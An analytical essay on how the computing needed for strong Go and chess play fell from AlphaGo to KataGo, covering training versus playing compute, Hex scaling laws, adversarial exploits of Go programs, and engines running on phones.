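The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people were giving the program's new methods too much credit. AlphaGo was over 1,200 points ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen when running on the cluster, but only about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone with 48 processors and one graphics chip. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors. He pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He concluded that on equal hardware it was probably better than its predecessors, but by much less than the headline result suggested.

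Brundage also thought the published comparison was slightly out of date. A new version of Zen with neural networks had briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server in January 2016, and Facebook's darkfmcts3 had reached a solid 5 dan.

Brundage's argument is convincing for the match with Fan Hui. DeepMind put Fan's rating at 2,908, so the single-machine AlphaGo, rated 2,890, would have been an even match for him. AlphaGo's expected score on the cluster was 79%, and it won eight of the ten games, counting the five informal games played at a faster pace. Without the cluster, DeepMind might have had to wait some months to beat a professional convincingly.

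Hardware is a weaker explanation for AlphaGo's lead over other programs. The version with one graphics chip is a poor baseline, because the single chip probably held back the rest of the machine. DeepMind also ran AlphaGo's search on the same 48 processors without the policy and value networks. That version was rated 1,457, about 470 points below Crazy Stone on 32 processors, so more processors alone did not produce the lead. Graphics chips alone did not produce it either. The largest version of darkfmcts3 used 64 of them, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, and still had an amateur rank.

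From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, the rating rose by about 600 points while the hardware's capacity grew up to 35-fold, or about five doublings. Large AlphaGo clusters gained roughly 50 points per doubling, so hardware may explain about 250 of the 600 points. AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's hardware and was rated another 1,446 points higher, so software produced all of that gain and also made up for the reduction in hardware.

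Brundage doubted that anyone could have built a superhuman program from AlphaGo's methods 10 or 20 years earlier, and that part of his case still holds. The single machine with four TPUs was more powerful than it sounds, because those four chips could do two to four times as many operations per second as AlphaGo Fan's whole cluster had actually done.

### How far playing compute has fallen at Lee Sedol's level

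Lee's rating in 2016 was about 3,500. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 at five seconds a move, so that setting is a reasonable starting point. At full capacity, 48 TPUs would do

48 × 92 trillion × 5 = about 22,000 trillion operations per move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of KataGo's best network at the time on the scale used for human professionals. Its estimates were 3,063 with 8 playouts a move and 4,500 with 512, a gain of about 240 points each time the playouts doubled. It also rated an older KataGo network, about as strong as the best one in Wu's paper, at roughly 3,560 with 1,600 playouts. The newer network would need only about 34 playouts to reach that rating, or about two doublings from 8.

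| Program | Playouts per move | Operations per playout | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | – | – | up to 22,000 trillion |
| KataGo, network about as strong as the best of 2019 | 1,600 | 7.1 billion | 11 trillion |
| KataGo, network of 2022 | 34 | 33 billion | 1.1 trillion |

Computing power fell about 20,000-fold from AlphaGo Lee to the KataGo of 2022 if the TPUs were always busy, or 2,000-fold if they ran at a tenth of their capacity. The second assumption is plausible, because AlphaGo Fan's graphics chips evaluated one position at a time to avoid delays, and each did less than 1 trillion operations a second, compared with 27 trillion for ELF's single chip. That difference comes partly from newer chips and partly from using them better.

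A rough check avoids comparing types of chip. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 rating points from searching for five seconds instead of playing its network's first choice. With a network half the size, it did 1,600 playouts in 0.4 seconds, so with the larger network it may have done around 10,000 in five seconds. Going from one playout to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, which works out to about 160 points per doubling. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero could halve its playouts nine times, a reduction of about 500-fold, before falling to AlphaGo Lee's rating. It also used a twelfth as many chips as AlphaGo Lee, so the total saving in TPU time is about 6,000-fold.

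This agrees with the KataGo estimate, but it also implies that nearly all of the fall had happened by October 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold fall between the two KataGo networks. The check probably overstates AlphaGo Zero's strength, because the program's rating rests almost entirely on games against other programs, and DeepMind's researchers warn that self-play inflates such ratings.

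The largest uncertainty is in matching the levels of play. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to place a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, on the human scale, and the two that gave ratings on that scale ranged from 3,174 to 3,813. At 240 points per doubling, that spread equals a factor of six in computation. Their ratings for KataGo also depend on a chain of comparisons that starts from the assumption that ELF would beat the world's best player 90% of the time. Other problems are smaller:

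- TPUs work with 8-bit whole numbers, while graphics chips usually use longer ones, so an operation on one is not the same as an operation on the other.
- The calculation leaves out the ordinary processors that played AlphaGo Lee's random games.
- In the actual match AlphaGo Lee had far more than five seconds for most moves. At a minute a move, the fall would be twelve times as large.

The best estimate is that the computing power needed fell by a factor of several thousand, though anything from a few hundred to 100,000 is possible. A factor of several thousand is 12 or 13 halvings in under seven years, or about one every six months, compared with one every 1.2 to 3.5 years in the chess comparisons. But AlphaGo Lee was an early version of a new kind of program, built to win one match, and it left a lot of room for savings. KataGo's training continued after 2022, so the total fall by 2026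 is probably larger.

One of the 176 graphics chips in AlphaGo Fan's cluster, at the speed it reached in 2015, could do the 1.1 trillion operations in one to two seconds. If the estimate of 34 playouts is about right, a single graphics chip of 2015 could have played at Lee Sedol's level, given a network that nobody yet knew how to train.

### Programs that lose to weak opponents

All these estimates express strength as a single number. Wang and colleagues showed how misleading that can be by training programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs played against fixed copies of KataGo, rather than against themselves as is normal in training, and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. They started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

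The researchers' first attacking program tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still matter. The attacker lost all 1,000 test games after this change, which barely affected KataGo's normal strength.

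A second attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
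| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 playouts a move. By the Elo formula, KataGo gained about 460 points against it between the first and last rows, or about 40 for each doubling of KataGo's playouts. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million playouts a move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer, so using more compute during play is an impractical defense against this attack.

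Amateurs can beat the attacker, but people can learn its trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS without computer help. In one of those wins, KataGo had nine handicap stones. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 playouts a move. Other people have used the method against ELF OpenGo and several other programs. The weakness is probably common to programs trained in this way, including DeepMind's. Wang and colleagues cite a separate project in which a specially trained opponent won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 playouts a move.

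From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 playouts a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 playouts a move and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way, so the new training had made the attack harder but had not removed the weakness.

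These results cast doubt on any conclusion that relies on a chain of opponents. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses such a chain to date superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May, and a later version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the later one should win more than half. But amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so such reasoning can fail badly.

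It probably does not fail in Grace's case, because no program in that chain had trained specifically to beat another. The compute estimates also assume an opponent who has not trained specifically to beat the program. Professionals used KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. A few dozen playouts are probably enough to match Lee Sedol against opponents who play normal Go, but even 100,000 may not be enough against someone who has learned the attack.

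## Computing spent in training, and how it replaces computing during play

The 2022 version of KataGo could match Lee Sedol with about 34 playouts a move because its network already suggested good moves and judged positions well. Training that network took an enormous amount of computing, so whether the fall in computing during play is a real saving depends on how training compute changed over the same years.

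### How self-play training works

AlphaGo Zero started with a network full of random numbers, so its first games were nonsense. It improved by repeating a loop that Silver and colleagues describe:

1. The program plays games against itself, with 1,600 playouts for each move. For every position it records π, the share of the playouts that went to each move, and z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
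2. The computer adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its evaluation v comes closer to z.
3. The program plays new games with the adjusted network.

In the second step the computer reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is smallest when p equals π. The third discourages large weights θ, so that the network doesn't simply memorize the games.

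The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search examines the replies and uses 60% of its playouts on that move. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60%. When a similar position comes up again, the network gives the move a higher probability at once, and the search can use its playouts to look further ahead. Over millions of games, the results of old searches accumulate in the weights, so later searches don't have to repeat that work.

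DeepMind's first training run lasted three days and used 4.9 million games, and the program became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and used 29 million games.

Developers do this computing only once, because copying the finished network to another device takes almost none. The program chooses the moves for both sides in a self-play game, so 4.9 million self-play games take as much searching as 9.8 million games against people at the same 1,600 playouts a move. No single owner could justify that much computing, but divided among a million owners it is equivalent to about ten games each.

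### The fall in training compute

| Program | Chips | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs for self-play | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 13 to 14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | 26 to 27 V100s on average | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |
| KataGo, networks of 2022 | various | – | over 41 GPU-years (V100 equivalent) |

The V100 is a graphics chip for data centers. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi in separate runs. The total for its Go run comes from Wu and may be too high. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, or 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps. At that pace, the whole run would have taken about 19 TPU-years.

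Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's strength in Go with about an eighth of the training compute. An earlier estimate, which they use, found that the full AlphaZero run took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the reduction is 4.4 × 700/390, or about 8 times. They warn that this was one research group's progress over about a year, and that they count only the final training run.

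The estimate may also combine the strength of one version of AlphaGo Zero with the training computation of another. The 40-day run took about 12 times as much computation as the three-day run, because it played six times as many games with a network twice the size. AlphaZero's published training curve compares it with the three-day version, which the finished AlphaZero beat by only 60 games to 40. But the factor of 4.4 fits the 40-day run better. If the three-day run had taken 4.4 times as much computation as AlphaZero's, then AlphaZero, which used 800 playouts a move, could have played only about 2.2 million games. It would have had to train on each position about nine times, compared with about twice for AlphaGo Zero. If the 4.4 refers to the 40-day run, AlphaZero needed about one and a half times as much computation as the three-day version to reach the same strength, so it saved no computation.

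KataGo is much better evidence. It overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training compute on the same type of chip, and the two programs' final networks were the same size. When both programs used 1,600 playouts a move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games, so training with less compute did not increase the compute needed for play. Wu also estimates that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

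To find out which changes mattered, Wu did several training runs of about two days each, leaving out one change each time. The table shows how many times longer training took to reach the same rating without each change.

| Change | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65 |
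| Global pooling | Information from the whole board reaches every part of the network | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network receives facts about the position, such as which stones an opponent can chase down and capture | 1.55 |
| Playout cap randomization | Only some moves get a deep search | 1.37 |
| Auxiliary policy target | The network also learns to predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
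| Forced playouts and target pruning | The search tries unlikely moves, and the program removes the wasted playouts before training | 1.25 |

The largest factor comes from giving the network more detailed feedback. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, a record of who owned each point shows the network which part of the board it got wrong, which the result alone doesn't show.

Playout cap randomization addresses a conflict between the network's two tasks. Each game produces only one result, so learning to predict the winner requires many games, but quick searches are good enough for playing them. Learning to choose moves requires deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats what the network already suggests. KataGo at first searched 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and used only the deep searches as training examples. That averages 225 positions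 a move, so it could play more than twice as many games as it could by searching 600 on every move.

Together the six factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that the short test runs understate the gains, since several changes became more useful as training went on. He attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. Another likely reason is that KataGo started with small networks and switched to larger ones as it improved. By Wu's rough measure, the first network needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the last, and KataGo switched to the full size only after seven and a half days of the run. Wu's tests did not measure the effect of this growth separately.

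### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from random play in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the computer for the final run cost $43.20. The program was about level with Stockfish 13 when it used 100,000 playouts a move and Stockfish searched 200,000 nodes a move. Braun estimates that 100,000 playouts would take less than five seconds on one of those cards. Stockfish searches 200,000 nodes in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor core.

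*Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that training an AlphaZero-like chess program would likely cost tens of millions of dollars. The ratio of that cost to $43 does not measure progress, because AlphaZero played at a far higher standard, beating a Stockfish that had 64 threads and a minute a move. Braun's program gained very little strength from further training, so running the same method for longer would probably not bring it to AlphaZero's level.

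Some of the savings in Braun's run came from using the chips better. In one test, a network adapted to 8-bit arithmetic evaluated about 135,000 positions a second with an optimized library, compared with 60,000 with ordinary software at higher precision. Attempts to reduce search were less successful. Braun tried KataGo's mix of deep and quick searches, with 600 playouts on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The quick searches accounted for 43% of the work without producing examples of good moves, and Braun had no evidence that the extra games made up for this. Game results are less scarce in chess than in Go because chess games are shorter, so a saving measured in one game may not carry over to another.

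In another experiment, Braun let the program stop a search early when more playouts seemed unlikely to help. This removed about 14% of the playouts but shortened the training cycle by only about 3%. The chips were adjusting the network while the program played, so much of the search had not been lengthening the cycle.

*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) finds that AlphaZero also wastes computing by starting every training game from the opening position. Programs can instead start some games from interesting positions in earlier ones. One such method, Go-Exploit, learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero and became stronger at Connect Four and at Go on a 9×9 board. Braun used a similar method for about half of the games. *Search-contempt* proposes changing the search so that training games contain fewer draws, but says only that this might save a lot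 of computing.

### The exchange rate between training and play

Jones measured how computing in training and computing during play substitute for each other in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 programs of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each version fell short of perfect play.

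Jones found the highest rating that any program reached with each amount of training compute. At the lowest amounts, play is close to random and more training makes no difference. The rating then climbs by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute, until it levels off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

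Jones summarizes the slope as a rule that a program needs about twice its opponent's training compute to win two games out of three. (A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute is 150 per doubling, which implies a slightly higher score of 70%.) He compares this to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Programs may acquire strategies during training in a similar way, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

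He then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board. Ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much playing compute, until the search was down to a single node. If T is training compute and P the playing compute needed for a fixed rating, then

P₂ = P₁ · (T₂/T₁)^(−1.18).

Suppose a developer trains a Hex program with 10^15 operations, and the program then needs 150 million operations a move, or about 300 evaluations by a small network, to reach some rating. With ten times the training, it would need only 10 million operations a move, or about 20 evaluations if the network stays the same size. The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and each move saves 140 million, so the savings equal the extra training after about 64 million moves. If the program makes 30 moves a game, that is a little over two million games. One owner would never play that many,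 but a million owners would together reach that total after about two games each.

The near-equal exchange rate between computation in training and computation during play surprised Jones. He had expected computation during play to be much more effective, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. Nobody has shown that the near-equal rate holds for full-sized Go or for chess.

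Other games give a very different slope for training. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They describe strength by a power law. If programs i and j had training compute Cᵢ and Cⱼ, the expected score of i is

1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α).

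Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 in both games, which is 220 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute. A program trained with twice its opponent's compute would score 59%, and one trained with about 3.5 times as much would score two thirds. By their calculation, Jones's results correspond to α = 1.3. They do not know why the two values differ so much. The two studies used different games, and Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

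Network size also affects how far training can replace computing during play, because a larger network learns more from the same games but needs more computation at every node. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows as roughly the 0.62 power of the compute available for training. If their rule applies to Go and chess, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the amount of computation DeepMind used to train them. Choosing small networks may not have been a mistake, because they take less computation to run. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four programs equal playing compute, larger networks did better only up to a certain size, beyond which they left too little time for search. That size was larger when the programs had more playing compute.

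A developer can also train a large network and then teach a small one, the student, to imitate its results. Braun did this with a student about one thirteenth the size of the original. The student was rated 2,873 with 100,000 playouts a move, while the original was rated 2,925 with only 1,000. In an earlier test, a student of similar size needed 850 playouts to match the original's strength with 64, but it could do only 186 in the time the original took to do 64. The student did less arithmetic per position, but other work in the search took up much of the time this saved.

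### Play with no search

A program that relies entirely on its training, with no search, evaluates the current position once and plays the move with the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 when it played this way and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds. AlphaGo Fan, which ran on a cluster and beat a professional in 2015, was rated 3,144.

One evaluation by AlphaGo Zero's larger network takes about 34 billion operations. The AlphaGo Fan cluster did roughly 500 to 800 trillion in five seconds, the time it had for each move. Without search, the network came within 90 rating points of the cluster using about 1/20,000 of the computation per move. Both ratings come from games between programs, so they don't prove that the network alone would have beaten the professional whom AlphaGo Fan beat.

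Braun's chess program depends much more on search.

| Playouts per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 with limited nodes, so they can't be compared with human ratings or DeepMind's. Without search, the program scored 44% against Stockfish limited to 1,000 nodes a move. Braun's network was small and its training was short, so this result doesn't show that chess networks must be weak without search. But chess positions often depend on exact sequences of captures and checks, which a network can only estimate unless it is combined with at least a short search.

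### Software progress or computation moved to an earlier date

A program may play well on little hardware because its methods are better or because its developers did most of the computing in advance. A rating list that holds hardware constant can't separate the two, so both appear as software progress. Jones reduced playing compute 15-fold without changing his method, by training for longer or with a larger network. On such a list, this would look like 15-fold software progress. Stockfish's NNUE network also benefits from computation on other machines, because a much larger network scored its training positions.

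If AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 playouts a move throughout its 40-day run, its training took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. With that much computation, the AlphaGo Fan cluster could have chosen about 360 million moves, enough for nearly five million games. The comparison slightly favors AlphaGo Fan because it leaves out the computation used to train AlphaGo Fan.

But moving computation from play to training cannot explain a fall in the computation used for both. KataGo beat ELF with a fiftieth of the training compute, equal playouts and a network of the same size, which is clear evidence of software progress. DeepMind's gain of about 1,200 Elo points from a better network design alone is also clear evidence.

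Longer training could explain anything from two fifths of the later fall in KataGo's playing compute, on a logarithmic scale, to all of it. By Wang and colleagues' figures, KataGo's 2022 networks took at least 29 times as much training compute as the 2019 run, while the playing compute needed to match Lee Sedol fell about tenfold. At Jones's exchange rate, 29 times the training compute would replace about 53 times the playing compute, more than the whole fall. At Neumann and Gros's slope, it would add only about 320 Elo. KataGo gained about 240 Elo for each doubling of its playouts, so 320 Elo is worth about a 2.5-fold increase in playing compute.

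Even a full count of the computing used in a training run leaves out the experiments that developers ran beforehand. Braun's $43.20 covers one run, with settings that Braun had worked out in earlier runs, and Wu's 1.4 GPU-years cover only KataGo's main run. Such experiments are part of developing better software, and people who later use the same method don't have to repeat them.

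## Strong play on phones, tablets and laptops

A phone can run a strong network that somebody else has trained, so its owner needs only enough computing power to play. The date when phones could first match a professional depends on which device, time per move and professional you choose. Phones and tablets of similar age can differ threefold in speed, and a program with a minute a move can search twelve times as much as one with five seconds. The professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were about 600 rating points apart when they played AlphaGo.

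A reasonable definition of strong play on a phone is that an ordinary phone, with no network connection and at most a minute a move, wins more than half of its even games against a typical professional. A stricter definition requires it to beat the world's best player at five seconds a move. Under either definition, the phone has to do the computing itself. By 2012 some Go apps could instead send the position to a large computer elsewhere. One member of the forum thread *Strongest 19x19 AI on the iphone app store?* objected that such an app has no playing strength and is only a communication device.

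Playing strength also depends on the software. An old phone that plays at amateur level with programs from its own time may play above that level with a program written years later.

### Chess

If a grandmaster counts as the professional, handheld computers met the first definition in chess by 2008. That year Pocket Fritz 3, a program for pocket computers, won the Mercosur Cup in Argentina with six wins and four draws, a point ahead of the grandmaster Axel Bachmann, according to *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney*. In the thread *Pocket Fritz 4*, Harvey Williamson, a member of the team behind its chess engine, HIARCS, gives its performance rating (the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score) as 2,691. The field's average rating of 2,410 suggests a figure nearer 2,650, but both are well above 2,500, the usual standard for a grandmaster.

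Pocket Fritz 4 did better in Buenos Aires in August 2009, winning nine games and drawing one on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* and ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) both put its performance rating at 2,938, while Wikiwand's *Pocket Fritz* puts it at 2,898. The two figures probably come from different versions of the Elo formula. The ten opponents had an average rating of 2,427. For a score of 95%, the usual formula adds 512 points to that average, giving 2,939, and the version based on the normal distribution adds 470, giving 2,897.

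Pocket Fritz's result is good evidence that it played at grandmaster strength, but weak evidence that it was any stronger. Ten games are too few to support HIARCS's comparison of the 2,938 figure with Kasparov's peak rating, which was lower. Only three of the opponents were grandmasters, and the strongest was rated 2,522. A player rated 2,670 would expect to score 80% against this field and, if a fifth of the games were draws, would do as well as Pocket Fritz about one time in ten.

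Neither company reports how many positions a second the phone searched. A current program's speed on that phone is easier to estimate. The Raspberry Pi Zero W has a processor of the same family running at 1 GHz, and it runs Stockfish 17.1 at 2,200 positions a second. At the phone's 528 MHz, Stockfish would search about 1,200. Petersen's slowed Stockfish 13 searched only 300 a second and still earned a rating of 2,867 against an old chess computer.

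A current phone has far more computing power than it needs to play strong chess. Geekbench (2026), a benchmark to which owners upload results, lists the iPhone 17 Pro with six cores and a clock speed of 4.26 GHz. Even if one of those cores were faster than the Raspberry Pi's only in proportion to its clock speed, which greatly understates the difference, Stockfish would search about 9,400 positions a second, or 1.7 million in three minutes. Stockfish 8, a much older version, needed about 83,000 positions a move to reach Kasparov's level.

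### Go apps before neural networks

Early Go programs on phones played at the level of a middling amateur. In June 2010, American Go E-Journal's *Igowin Brings "Many Faces" to iPhone, iPod & iPad* (2010) announced that the Monte Carlo search from a desktop program, The Many Faces of Go, was available on the iPhone. An iPad version followed in October, and *Many Faces Releases iPad App* (2010) reports that its developer, David Fotland, rated it at about 1 dan on the 9×9 board and 3 kyu on the full board. Faster devices made such programs stronger with no change to the software. SmartGo (2010), a rival developer, told customers that its app played better on an iPhone 3GS than on the older 3G, and would play better still on the iPad.

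Crazy Stone shows how much the hardware mattered. It held a rank of 4 to 5 dan on the KGS server in 2011, when its publisher brought it to the iPhone. In *Crazy Stone for iOS*, a player of about 3 or 4 kyu reported easily beating the phone version at its highest level and guessed that it was 6 or 7 kyu. The same player lost to the iPad version and agreed with others who rated it 1 or 2 kyu. These are impressions from a few games, but the gap of about ten grades between the phone version and the one on KGS is too large to be a mistake. Shorter thinking times on the phone probably explain part of it.

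Figures for the Monte Carlo program Aya suggest how much search the phones lacked. According to programmers cited by Hyperpape in *How strong MCTS bots work these days* (2013), Aya could hold 1 kyu on KGS with 1,200 playouts a move and 1 dan with 2,500. Aya replaced the engine of an Android app in 2016, at the time of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, in an update that took three years to prepare. The publisher's description, reposted by Mergeek, claims that the change raised the app's top level from 8 kyu to 3 dan.

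Crazy Stone then added a neural network. Unbalance's *CrazyStone DeepLearning* lists the app's top level as 5 dan on KGS and the free version's as 2 dan. The free version dates from July 2017, according to MWM's *CrazyStone DeepLearning*. The 5 dan rating may be too high for slower phones, since Laskos estimated about 3 dan on a phone at five to ten seconds a move. On either estimate, the best phone programs of 2017 played at the level of strong amateurs.

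### Networks of professional strength

In November 2018 the programmer Yuji Ichikawa released A Master of Go, an iPad app that ran the network of ELF OpenGo, a program that had beaten leading professionals 20–0 that year. In his launch post on a forum, he reported up to 170 playouts a second on the newest iPad Pro. The first version ran only on tablets, because the full board was too big for a phone's screen, but iPhone owners were using the app by October 2019.

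Ichikawa has published speeds for several generations of Apple devices. The figures below are from the App Store description of *A Master of Go*, except the iPhone XS figure, which is from an older description that RAWG reposted. All the speeds are for the same ELF network, so they also show how fast the hardware improved.

| Device | Chip | Year | Playouts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6 | A8 | 2014 | about 1 |
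| iPad Pro, 9.7-inch | A9X | 2016 | about 10 |
| iPhone XS | A12 | 2018 | over 150 |
| iPad mini | A15 | 2021 | over 200 |
| iPad Pro | M2 | 2022 | over 650 |

KataGo at first ran more slowly. Posts from 2020 in *"A Master of Go", iOS/iPadOS Go AI app* give 20 playouts a second on an iPhone 11 Pro with a network of 40 blocks (groups of layers), and 40 a second with one of 20 blocks. Ichikawa blamed global pooling, which ran slowly on Apple's chips but was one of the changes that had made KataGo's training more efficient. A year later wineandgolover (2021) measured nearly 200 visits (almost the same as playouts) a second with the 40-block network on an iPhone 13 Pro. The same phone had reached only 20 before an update to the app fixed a fault, so the tenfold gain came from software alone.

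Speeds on Android phones vary similarly. In *New android app "BadukAI"* (2020), a thread about an app that runs KataGo on the device, the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S7 reported around 20 visits a second using only the ordinary processor. The user lovego later described a phone with a much newer chip, the Dimensity 9000, that also reached only 20 visits a second with a 20-block network, apparently because the app was not using the chip's accelerator. After changing the settings, lovego got more than 400, apparently on the same chip. The app's developer asked for a repeat of the test in a standard position. On an empty or symmetrical board, many positions are mirror images of each other, and KataGo reuses the earlier result instead of running the network again, which inflates the count.

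Limeztone posted a more careful comparison in the thread on A Master of Go, made by running three KataGo networks for 100 seconds each from one position in AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol. Apple's laptops also use the M1 and M4 chips found in the newer tablets, so the results are a fair guide to what a laptop can do.

| Network | A12X, evaluations per second | M1 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (6 blocks) | 342 | 1,727 | 2,394 |
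| Middle (20 blocks) | 93 | 370 | 564 |
| Heavy (18 larger blocks, the strongest) | 10 | 215 | 303 |

The light network needs about a twenty-fourth of the middle one's arithmetic for each position, yet the M4 runs it only four times as fast. Small networks leave most of an accelerator idle, so on these chips they give up too much strength for the speed they gain. BadukAI's developer reached a similar conclusion for an Android phone in a post from October 2020. At equal playouts, KataGo's 20-block network was about 1,350 Elo stronger than the 10-block one. The smaller network ran eight times as fast on that phone, which allows three doublings of playouts in the same time, worth perhaps 200 Elo each. With that advantage counted, the larger network is still about 750 Elo stronger.

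### How a phone would do against a professional

There appears to be no documented match between a Go professional and a phone working on its own, so the date of the milestone has to be estimated. One possible starting point is ELF OpenGo, which examined about 80,000 positions a move when it beat the professionals. In rating KataGo, Wang and colleagues assume that ELF would have won 90% of its games against the world's best player, which equals a lead of 382 points. The estimate here also assumes that this lead applies at 80,000 positions a move. An iPhone XS does 9,000 playouts in a minute, which is about 3.1 doublings fewer than 80,000. If each doubling adds 160 to 200 points, the phone would lose 500 to 630 points and end up 120 to 250 below the best player.

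KataGo's strength curve comes from Wang and colleagues, who rate the 2022 network at 3,063 with 8 playouts and 4,500 with 512. The best human is rated 3,800. An iPhone 13 Pro does about 1,000 playouts in five seconds, but the curve ends at 512, so 4,500 is a cautious estimate of its rating. The 2020 network's strength is somewhere between that of the 2022 network and that of a weaker network rated 3,560 at 1,600 playouts. The ranges in the middle row are wide because they were calculated using each of those two networks.

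| Phone and network | Playouts per second | Rating relative to the best human, 5 seconds a move | 1 minute a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XS, ELF of 2018 | 150 | 700 to 970 below | 120 to 250 below |
| iPhone 11 Pro, KataGo of 2020 | 20 | 1,200 below to 140 above | 340 below to 700 above |
| iPhone 13 Pro, KataGo of 2022 | 200 | 700 above or more | 700 above or more |

On these figures, a phone could beat a typical professional at a minute a move by 2019 at the latest, and perhaps in late 2018 if someone had put the iPad app on an iPhone. At five seconds a move, the same phone would have been closer to Fan Hui's level. By 2022 a phone could meet the stricter standard of beating the best player at five seconds a move. The phone's 700-point margin over that player is only slightly larger than the 640-point spread between Wang and colleagues' different ways of placing a program on the human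 scale, but giving the phone more time per move would increase the margin.

Programs that run few playouts are especially weak at reading ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. A ladder can run for dozens of moves with only one sensible choice at each, and a shallow search may not reach the end. In 2019 Ichikawa wrote that the app needed at least a few hundred playouts to read simple ladders. This was a serious handicap on an iPhone 6, which ran one playout a second, though Ichikawa still thought the app was stronger there than most amateurs. Running few playouts is less of a problem for KataGo in ladders, because its network receives information about them as an input. All of these estimates assume a professional who plays normal Go. A professional who had learned the ring attack could probably beat KataGo on a phone, as people have beaten it on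 much larger machines.

The KataGo network of 2022 needs about 34 playouts a move to match Lee Sedol's rating, and each takes about twice the arithmetic of one by ELF. An iPhone 6 running it would therefore need around 70 seconds a move. If the number of playouts is wrong by a factor of six in either direction, the time would be between about 12 seconds and seven minutes. So a phone from 2014 may already have had the hardware to play at Lee's level in a slow game, though no program had yet beaten a professional on the full board. I would not put much weight on the exact time, since nobody seems to have tested this.

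### How fast phone computing has grown

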